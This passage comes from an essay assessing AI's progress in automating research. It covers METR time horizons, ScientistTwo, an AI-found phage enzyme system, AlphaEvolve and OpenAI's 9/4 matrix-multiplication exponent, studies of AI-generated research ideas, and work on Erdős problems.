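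MLE-bench, also from OpenAI, consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The original competitors' scores provide the human baseline. RE-Bench comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a program run faster. For comparison, 61 human experts tried the same problems, with eight hours for each attempt.

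The launch scores on these benchmarks are out of date. On CORE-Bench's hardest tasks, the best result rose from 21% in 2024 to 95% in December 2025, when Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved. On MLE-bench, the best agent would have won a medal in 17% of contests at launch and in more than half by early 2026. On PaperBench, the best agent scored 21% at launch in April 2025. Machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work.

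On RE-Bench, whether AI agents or human experts did better depended on how much time they had. With two hours per problem, the best agents of late 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. People gained much more from the extra time, which suggested that the length of a task was a good measure of its difficulty for AI.

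### METR's time horizon

METR has since built its best-known measurement around task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid people with relevant expertise to do them. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that these people had up to eight hours, and that METR took an average (the geometric mean) of the successful attempts as the task's length. Models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to their successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

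**odds of success = (h / t)^k**

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. So a model with a horizon of a working week can't be trusted with a week's work. The horizon is measured in human time, and the model itself often takes much less.

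Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's o3 reached nearly two hours in 2025. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6 at about 12. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on November 20. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in the original paper.

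The trend is more certain than the individual numbers. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR's suite had few very long tasks, and people had often guessed, rather than measured, how long those take. The November update added longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

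Even if an AI system's time horizon were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases would not be equally difficult to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

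### Tasks that need judgement

Most of METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check, but the November update added some that don't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were clearly below it a year earlier.

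The apparent support for the checkability hypothesis is confounded because the comparison changes two things at once. Designing a useful evaluation is hard to check, and it is also closer to inventing a technique than to running a routine experiment, because nobody has fixed the procedure or what would count as an answer. The update also has only a few judgement tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

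Evidence from ordinary company work supports this. OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. According to Faisal, the writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons on real tasks at an 80% success rate, and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's trend implies horizons 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 11 and five hours. People disagree about what the gap means. Real assignments can be vague or depend on things that only colleagues know, so some of the failures may have little to do with how hard the work is.

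### How one team rates its own agents

Another way to find out what AI does in research is to ask the researchers who use it. The ZGCM Team (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, did this after training a small open language model at Zhongguancun Academy in China. Nine core contributors each rated the agents' autonomy on 11 kinds of task, which gave 99 ratings. The scale had five levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
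|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with individual steps |
| 2 | Carries out a workflow that people have specified |
| 3 | Manages routine work, but people approve the important decisions |
| 4 | Plans, runs and revises the work alone, within goals that people set |
| 5 | Chooses research goals as well |

After looking at the ratings, the team agreed on a level for each task. It put experimentation and monitoring at level 4, along with deployment engineering, the work of getting a finished model ready for use. Model architecture and learning-algorithm design got level 2, and none of the nine contributors rated either above 3. The other seven tasks got level 3. In one example the team gives of work agents did alone, the agents studied how data moved through the storage system and then changed the training software, which made training substantially faster.

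The depth hypothesis predicts this pattern, since new ideas matter more in design than in monitoring. But checking a result also takes longer in design. A test that the team uses to track a model's abilities during development takes two or three minutes. To choose the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to earlier ones, the team trained six versions on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. At the speeds it reports, training even the fastest version would have taken about a day and a half on eight processors, long enough for an agent to try hundreds of small fixes.

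The ratings are also only one team's opinion of its own way of working. The raters had built the model, and nobody outside the team tested how well the agents did. The scale measures how much people delegated rather than the quality of the results, so a low score for architecture could mean that agents were bad at it or that the researchers preferred to do it themselves. The team calls the ratings judgements, not measurements, and warns against relying on small differences between the averages. The gap between levels 2 and 4 is large enough to take seriously for this project, but it might be very different at a laboratory with stronger models or more computing power.

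### ScientistTwo and its AI reviewers

Google's ScientistTwo also does the design work (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *ScientistTwo*, 2026). A person supplies a research problem, which in the tests came from a published machine-learning paper. The system looks for weaknesses in the existing method, proposes improvements and tries the most novel ones on part of a benchmark. It drops those that do much worse than the original and tunes the promising ones before running them on the whole benchmark. It then removes parts of the new method to see which ones matter (an ablation study) and writes a paper. At most stages, one agent does the work and a second, the critic, accepts it, rejects it or sends it back for more work.

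ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of 107 cases, with an average gain of 25.2%. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews papers, also gave ScientistTwo's papers higher average scores than it gave papers accepted at two leading conferences, ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.

The review scores are the weaker evidence. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 027* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* that they come from an AI reviewing AI work. The system also revises each paper and runs extra experiments until its own simulated reviewer is satisfied. If the two AI reviewers have similar preferences and blind spots, this revision will raise the final score whether or not the science improves. Most of the human papers were presumably written for human referees, so they had no such advantage. A fairer test would have human experts judge both kinds of paper without knowing which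 were which.

The 86 improvements are better evidence because they come from running code, but choosing the best of many ideas can inflate them. If 20 useless ideas each have a 5% chance of beating the published result by luck, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. ScientistTwo lowers this risk by testing on several datasets, and a gain of 25% is usually too big to be luck. The surest check would be to run the finished methods on data that played no part in choosing them.

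Most of the work between the initial idea and the paper is routine, and ScientistTwo does it without human help. Its new methods might belong in the middle tier, depending on whether other researchers reuse them.

### An enzyme system in viral DNA

Some long, routine jobs in biology are done entirely on a computer, and one of them led to a much-publicised result in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that AI agents had found a new system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Biologists already use such enzymes in the laboratory, and they have good reason to look for more, since the heat-resistant enzyme that made PCR practical came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring.

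*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI agents that were told to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them, and sent 19 reports to the human scientists.

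An agent made the important find during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noted seeing a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The human team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. The row resembles the repeats in a CRISPR system, but ART lacks the other genes that normally accompany them.

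Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why an ordinary search program might have missed this discovery. Such a program sorts its results by features people chose in advance, so it overlooks oddities nobody thought to list. Human experts can spot them, but none has time to read billions of sequences.

People did all the laboratory work. They found that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules, which made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA in published data from one infected bacterium. The team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for.

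| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question and the database | People |
| Searching the database and scoring candidates | AI agents |
| Noticing the repeats and checking the literature | An AI agent |
| Reviewing the 19 reports | People |
| Testing the RNA in the laboratory | People |
| Working out what the system does | Nobody yet |

By the tests for the three tiers, the AI's contribution belongs in the lowest one, though it is an unusually good example. The agents were given the question and used known methods. They found the pattern in nature rather than inventing a technique, and the human team came up with the idea of having agents search a database this way. ART has not changed any of biology's concepts either. Only one step, noticing the repeats, doesn't fit the definition of a routine experiment, because nobody had listed them as a possible answer. If somebody later turns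 ART into a tool for editing DNA, that tool will be a new technique, as CRISPR gene editing was, and the credit for inventing it will go to whoever works out how to use ART that way.

Some critics object to crediting the AI with a discovery at all. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports the view that new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools, so calling an AI system the discoverer misrepresents how science works. The announcement also annoyed some biologists. One argued in a widely shared post that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part, and others complained of hype and pointed to earlier work.

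The collective view applies to this case, since the agents relied on DNA sequences that other people had collected and on decades of research into similar enzymes. It also applies to human discoveries. Watson and Crick needed Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data, and historians still credit them with discovering the double helix. The objection is a good reason to divide the credit by step, as the table does, but it doesn't affect the tier, which depends on what the result changes for other researchers. The complaint that this was the easy part matters more here, because it is consistent with placing the work in the lowest tier.

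### Experiments at the laboratory bench

Machines have run their own physical experiments for years, but King notes that the robot Adam worked only in one narrow and highly structured area of biology. Language models can take on a wider range of experiments. In work announced in February 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to try to make proteins more cheaply outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the measurements to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of producing a test protein was about 40% lower than with the previous best method.

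The experiment suited a closed loop very well because the goal was a single number, robots could test thousands of mixtures at once, and each round gave the model clear feedback. It was a huge parameter sweep, though the recipe could also count as a technique if other laboratories adopt it. Biology as a whole suits closed loops less well. Zitnik and colleagues find that the evidence that AI can go from a hypothesis to an experiment to a better hypothesis is still often anecdotal, and that models will have to learn from sparse, late and noisy results.

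Protein design shows how far AI can get without feedback. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a good binder can be a first step towards a drug. People provided the initial instructions and had very little involvement after that. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, outside companies made and tested the designs and found working binders for 14 of 15 targets. In many cases, Claude also did better than the entrants in design competitions for the same targets.

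When one session covered all 15 targets, 26.7% of one Claude model's designs worked, as did 22.6% of another's. At the higher rate, a laboratory would need to test about four designs, on average, to find one that works. Success rates on individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so the first design would probably work for some targets, while many tests might produce nothing for others.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic links AI's slower progress in the life sciences to the cost of verification. Results for routine experiments are largely consistent with this explanation. In machine learning, agents run whole sequences of experiments for hours. In laboratory sciences, they do so mainly where someone has built an automated laboratory around an easily repeated measurement.

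Some of the delay in biology may come from a shortage of robots rather than the time it takes to check results. An agent can start a training run by typing a command, but it cannot handle lab equipment. If the shortage of robots is the cause, agents in an automated laboratory should do almost as well as they do on computers, even in experiments that take months. If checking is the cause, they should still do much worse in slow experiments than in quick ones.

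### Twelve problems for biology

A list of twelve unsolved problems published in September 2026 could help separate how checkable a problem is from how deep it is. The biologist Samuel Rodriques, of Edison Scientific and FutureHouse, calls them the "Millennium Problems for biology", after the seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Torres, Rodriques chose only problems whose answers an ordinary laboratory could check within days to weeks by measuring something objective.

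The twelve problems are supposed to be hard, so most of them are unlikely to be routine experiments. The list is useful because the experiment that checks a solution is routine. If AI solves most of the problems while still struggling with easier biological work that takes years to verify, that will be strong evidence that checkability matters more than depth. If it fails on them despite the fairly quick checks, depth will look more important, or perhaps biologists don't yet have the data that the solutions require.

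Even quick laboratory experiments are slow compared with running a program. A laboratory that tests 96 candidates at a time, the number that fit on a standard plate, and waits two weeks for each set of results can check about 2,500 in a year. A computer can check that many short programs in an afternoon. Systems that work by producing enormous numbers of guesses will therefore be able to test far fewer wrong ones than they can in mathematics, and a model that solves one of the twelve will need to make good guesses from the start.

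## Inventing techniques: algorithms, methods and research ideas

AI was inventing algorithms before it could run a research project, because programs are quick to test. Whether such an algorithm belongs in the middle tier depends on what other people have since done with it.

### Evolving a program

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to a puzzle that generalises the card game Set. Each card has four features, each with three possible values, and players look for three cards that, on each feature, are either all alike or all different. The puzzle is to find the largest collection of cards without such a trio, which has 20 cards in the original game. With eight features, the largest known collection had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with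 512.

The researchers wrote a program that goes through the cards in some order and adds each one unless it would complete a trio. The AI wrote only the rule that set the order. A language model received a few of the best rules so far and wrote a new one. An evaluator then ran the program with the new rule and counted the cards it had added. High-scoring rules went into a pool from which the system drew its next examples.

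Keeping the best attempts and building on them means a search needs far fewer attempts. Suppose a good program needs ten improvements, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the next one. Guessing all ten at once would take about 10^30 attempts, but finding them one at a time takes about 10,000. This only works if every improvement raises the score. If the score stayed at zero until all ten were in place, there would be no way to tell which attempts to keep.

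AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts the AI may change and writes the scoring function. Its most famous results are in matrix multiplication, a problem that shows the strengths and limits of this kind of search.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, you combine each row of the first with each column of the second. If the first has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the top right entry of the product is af + bh. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, for a total of eight. For two n-by-n matrices, the same method takes n³ multiplications.

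In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to do the two-by-two case with seven. He computed the top right entry as

**a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af + bh**

This still takes two multiplications, but a(f − h) can also be used for the bottom right entry, and (a + b)h for the top left. Sharing products saves one multiplication overall but requires some extra additions.

The saving grows with matrix size because the letters can stand for blocks of numbers. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two grid of two-by-two blocks, so multiplying two such matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of this reduce the count from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. Virginia Vassilevska Williams explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that people can't look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best algorithm,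 but they can build an algorithm for it from a fast method for small matrices.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power for which about n^ω operations are enough to multiply two n × n matrices when n is very large. Strassen's method gives an upper bound of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. ω can't be less than 2, because an algorithm has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

Like Strassen, AlphaEvolve looked for better ways to multiply small matrices. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. For four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, it needed 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. Applying the new method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79, slightly better than Strassen's 2.81. Theorists had already proved by other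 means that a much lower exponent is possible.

### Decades of small gains

Most of the progress after Strassen came from indirect arguments. The laser method, from the 1980s, starts with a calculation that needs few multiplications but isn't quite matrix multiplication. It combines many copies of that calculation and discards parts until separate matrix products remain. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had used it to get the exponent below 2.376. Later gains were tiny. *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication* (Davie and Stothers, 2013) extended the Coppersmith–Winograd argument and reached 2.37369.

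AlphaEvolve helped with the last of these refinements. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) started from an optimisation problem in which any valid solution proves an upper bound on ω. They reformulated it with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000 and designed a new program to search for good values, which lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the search program, bringing the total reduction to 0.000162. So AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of a very small improvement, using a method that people had developed over decades.

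| Search | What people supplied | What the evaluator measured | What the AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, 2023 | The card puzzle and a program that adds cards one by one | Number of cards collected | The ordering rule |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Matrix sizes and a standard numerical search | Number of multiplications, and how reliably the search found the best method | The numerical search |
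| AlphaEvolve, August 2026 | The laser method, a reformulated problem and a new optimiser | The bound on ω | The optimiser |

### OpenAI's method of October 2026

OpenAI then abandoned the laser method. In late September, its collection of AI-written mathematics first included a bound below 2.258, and a preprint dated October 2 lowered this to 9/4, or 2.25, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The total drop since August was about 750 times as large as the August improvement.

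| Method | Upper bound on ω | Increase in cost when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 5.19 times |
| Refined laser method, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

The new method builds matrix products out of polynomial products, which take surprisingly few multiplications. Multiplying 2 + 3x by 4 + 5x term by term takes four multiplications. But the answer has only three coefficients, so its values at three points determine it. At x = 0 the value is 2 × 4 = 8, at x = 1 it is 5 × 9 = 45, and at x = −1 it is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The only quadratic with these values is 8 + 22x + 15x², and finding the values took three multiplications.

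Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version of the argument that is easier to follow than the original. Suppose you want to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Instead of doing this directly, you multiply A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable. That takes c multiplications. If you shift the results and add them up, everything in the middle cancels and you get

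**AP₁ − z^c · AP₍c+1₎**

If c is large enough, the two remaining products don't overlap, so you can read off AP₁ and then work out the others one by one. This gives you c + 1 products for the work of c. But each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials you started with, which cancels the saving.

OpenAI's construction gets around this by using the empty space between AP₁ and the shifted final product. It is wide enough to hold part of yet another product, so c multiplications now give c + 2 useful results, and the inputs are no longer than before. Pass generalised this step, repeated it in many variables and turned the result into a recipe for matrices. For any fixed c, the recipe can achieve any exponent above

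**(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)**

The 2 comes from the two extra results, and the 3 comes from the work the longer inputs require. With c = 10, the formula gives about 2.367, which already beats the August record. With c = 100, it gives 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

### Did anyone reuse it?

OpenAI's proof showed that fast algorithms must exist but did not give one. Mathematicians built on it within a month. Pass wrote out an explicit algorithm, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field (a number system in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide).

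Following work by Uznański, Amanov and colleagues also applied the method to rectangular matrices. They showed, for example, that multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes slightly more than n⁴ operations. The product has n⁴ entries, so this is almost as fast as possible.

The method therefore passes the test for a technique, because other people understood it, simplified it and used it to prove things that OpenAI had not. But nearly all of this work is still about multiplying matrices, so the method has not yet shown the range of something like PCR. It also won't speed up ordinary computers. Pass calls the explicit algorithm "galactic", meaning that it would help only with absurdly large matrices.

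Its originality is harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for new lemmas and constructions in 38 of these groups. Xie rates the 9/4 argument as new for a bound on ω, but notes that its overall plan resembles an earlier 2026 paper by Alman and Li that OpenAI did not cite. Across the 38 groups, the manuscripts repeatedly applied established theorems in new settings. Xie found many apparently new devices inside proofs but no new foundational theory. These findings are provisional because Xie used Claude for the first reading and the literature comparisons, and the sample favors famous problems.

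The survey also includes an example of reuse outside matrix multiplication. One manuscript contains a lemma about circuits with three layers of logic gates. Xie combined it with known methods to prove a lower bound on the number of gates in circuits with any fixed number of layers, three or more. This is good evidence that at least one AI-written lemma is useful beyond its original proof, though Xie was looking for a new use.

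### Why the exponent is exactly 9/4

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) says opinions on the question depended on a sense of how the world should be. Amanov and colleagues had shown that the ingredients of the October proof could not get below 9/4, but a different method might have done better.

On November 24 OpenAI proved that no algorithm can beat 9/4 by a fixed margin. The proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, one could use it to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. Repeating this would eventually make the network smaller than a lower limit that OpenAI proves separately.

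In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes that this lower bound surprised him more than the value of the exponent. He had never expected that proving ω is greater than 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. According to Maier, earlier lower bounds had shown only that matrix multiplication needs some constant multiple of n² products, which left open whether ω is greater than 2.

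OpenAI also wrote a proof of the result in Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt all 592 modules of the proof, and two separate checkers accepted them. The Lean version leaves out algorithms that use division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields.

Part of the November proof may be useful beyond the question it settles, even though nobody can improve the exponent any further. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed a second result inside the proof. It shows that a circuit testing whether all the items in a list are different needs a number of gates that grows faster than the length of the list. Earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the length. OpenAI's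 Lean proof covers the networks rather than ordinary circuits, and Go Check Yourself supplied a formal link between the two.

Evolutionary search could not have found this proof by scoring algorithms, because finding fast programs, however many, doesn't prove that no faster one exists. So AI can now invent techniques without a score that rises with every small improvement, though in this case Lean could still check the final proof quickly.

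The sequence is weaker evidence about whether depth or checkability matters more. AlphaEvolve beat Strassen's 49 multiplications in May 2025, and OpenAI's new method came 17 months later. A gap of several years would have been more likely if depth set the order, and almost no gap if only checkability mattered. The models also became much more capable in the meantime, which would explain a short delay on either view.

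### Two results about RSA

Cryptography shows why we need to assess records and techniques separately. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easier than working out the two primes from 3,233. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors takes an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can still check a proposed answer with one multiplication.

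From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that two people broke the record that month with help from AI coding agents. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit one. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. This was impressive engineering, and others may be able to reuse the faster software, but the records did not depend on a new factoring method.

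In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in older 1024-bit RSA. One involves protections for digital signatures, and the other involves the resources needed to factor many keys. A new attack can generally be reused against any system with the same weakness, so this work has a better claim to the middle tier than the factoring records do. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, though, because experts guided the agents. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge how original such attacks are, because laboratories now restrict access to some of their cryptographic findings.

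### Machine-learning methods that people adopted

Machine learning should be a good place to look for AI-invented techniques, since researchers quickly copy whatever makes training cheaper. The clearest examples of adoption predate today's agents. In 2017, Google researchers used an automated search to find better activation functions, the simple formulas that a neural network applies to its internal signals. The search selected a function they named Swish. Other researchers had already proposed the same function, so the search was partly a rediscovery, but it helped popularize the function. A component based on Swish, called SwiGLU, is now common in language models, including *ZGCM-1*, the small open model whose developers rated their own agents.

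Google researchers found the Lion optimiser in 2023 by evolving programs, much as FunSearch did but without a language model. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. Lion stores less information than Adam, the usual choice, and groups outside Google have used it. The researchers had to simplify the program the search produced to get the final rule.

AlphaEvolve's improvements are also in use, but mainly at Google, which built it. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. ScientistTwo's 86 improvements on published methods are more recent and cover a wider range of problems. But beating a benchmark does not make a method widely useful, and evidence that other laboratories have adopted methods from the newest research agents is hard to find.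 This may only be because the systems are new and adoption takes time. For now, the follow-up work on matrix multiplication is much stronger evidence of reuse than any from machine learning.

### Ideas that no program can score

A program or a proof checker tested each of these inventions. There is usually no such test for a research proposal, so researchers have asked human experts to judge AI's ideas.

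*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from 49 experts in natural language processing, who wrote one each, with ideas on the same topics from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts rated the ideas without knowing which were the AI's. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. The AI's ideas seemed slightly less feasible, although the study was too small to be sure.

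*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) next tested whether the ideas worked. Each of 43 recruited researchers received a human or AI idea at random and spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper about it, which reviewers then scored blind. After execution, scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. An idea can apparently look original because it leaves out difficulties that an experienced researcher would have anticipated.

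Both experiments covered only one field and used models that are now old. A much larger study from June 2026, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. They assessed ideas derived from their own papers, so they knew the subject well. The study found that AI's ideas covered a narrow range and lacked null hypotheses, which predict that a treatment or other factor has no effect.

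Narrowness matters because generating more ideas helps little if most of them are repeats. In the 2024 experiment, the AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. If every distinct idea had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being excellent, the chance of finding at least one excellent idea would be about 98% with 4,000 distinct ideas, but only 18% with 200.

The lack of null hypotheses matters because showing that something doesn't work can be very valuable. For example, the RECOVERY trial found that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients in hospital with Covid-19. Models may neglect null hypotheses because journals prefer positive results, so the literature they learn from is one in which most hypotheses seem to succeed. If so, better training data might help, and the neglect would be only weak evidence that AI lacks some deeper ability.

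Expert ratings also have weaknesses. Scientists may prefer ideas close to their own work, and the 2025 experiment showed that ratings given in advance can poorly predict how ideas turn out in practice. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how AI's ideas look to specialists than of how many would lead to discoveries.

### Measuring research taste

The ability to pick promising ideas, which researchers often call "research taste", is important for automated research because an agent that has it needs to run fewer experiments. The June 2026 study found that automated judges were weak, so a laboratory could not simply have one model propose ideas and another choose among them. But people are not very consistent either. In the 2024 experiment, reviewers agreed with one another about which ideas were good only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI judge agreed with them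 53% of the time.

A better test is to ask which of two ideas will work and then compare the answer with what happened. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave models pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which did better on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than chance. A model trained on past results and able to search for related papers was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of questions about language processing, it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%.

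So at least one part of taste can be learned, in this case from ideas that other people had already tested. This fits the checkability hypothesis well, because a judgement that seemed to need years of experience became easier to automate once researchers had a record of right and wrong answers. But predicting which method will win on a benchmark is a narrow skill. It doesn't include judging whether the benchmark measures anything important, or whether a different question would be more worth studying.

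## Famous open problems in mathematics: a test of the expected order

Mathematics is the best place to test whether conceptual depth holds AI back, because a computer can check a deep proof about as reliably as a shallow one. If AI can't form new concepts, it should solve the problems that known methods can solve and then get stuck for years on the rest. In February 2026, that was still a reasonable description of AI's progress. By December, AI had settled several problems that mathematicians had expected to need new ideas, so the question now is whether it found those ideas or settled the problems without them.

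### Where AI stood in February

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved questions, which a public database tracks. Feng and colleagues tried their agent Aletheia on the 700 it listed as open. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it for mistakes and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. Separating the checker from the writer helps because a model can often find flaws in a finished solution that it missed while writing it.

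Only 6.5% of Aletheia's gradable answers held up. It solved four open questions on its own, but most of the solutions were quite elementary. Feng and colleagues left out another problem, posed in 1980, because it was nearly identical to one in a 2012 selection test for China's high-school Olympiad team. Some problems evidently stay open for decades because few people have tried them.

Aletheia's most impressive independent result was a formula for eigenweights, constants that appear in a problem in arithmetic geometry. The agent did the mathematics without human help, using techniques from another field, algebraic combinatorics, that the mathematicians who first studied these constants didn't know. Even so, Feng and colleagues rated none of their results above publication grade.

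Scores on problems with known answers were rising fast. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, went from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. AI systems together solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch. Both tests measure real skill, but neither can show that AI has gone beyond what mathematicians already know how to do, because someone had to solve each problem before it could be included.

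### Counterexamples from May to July

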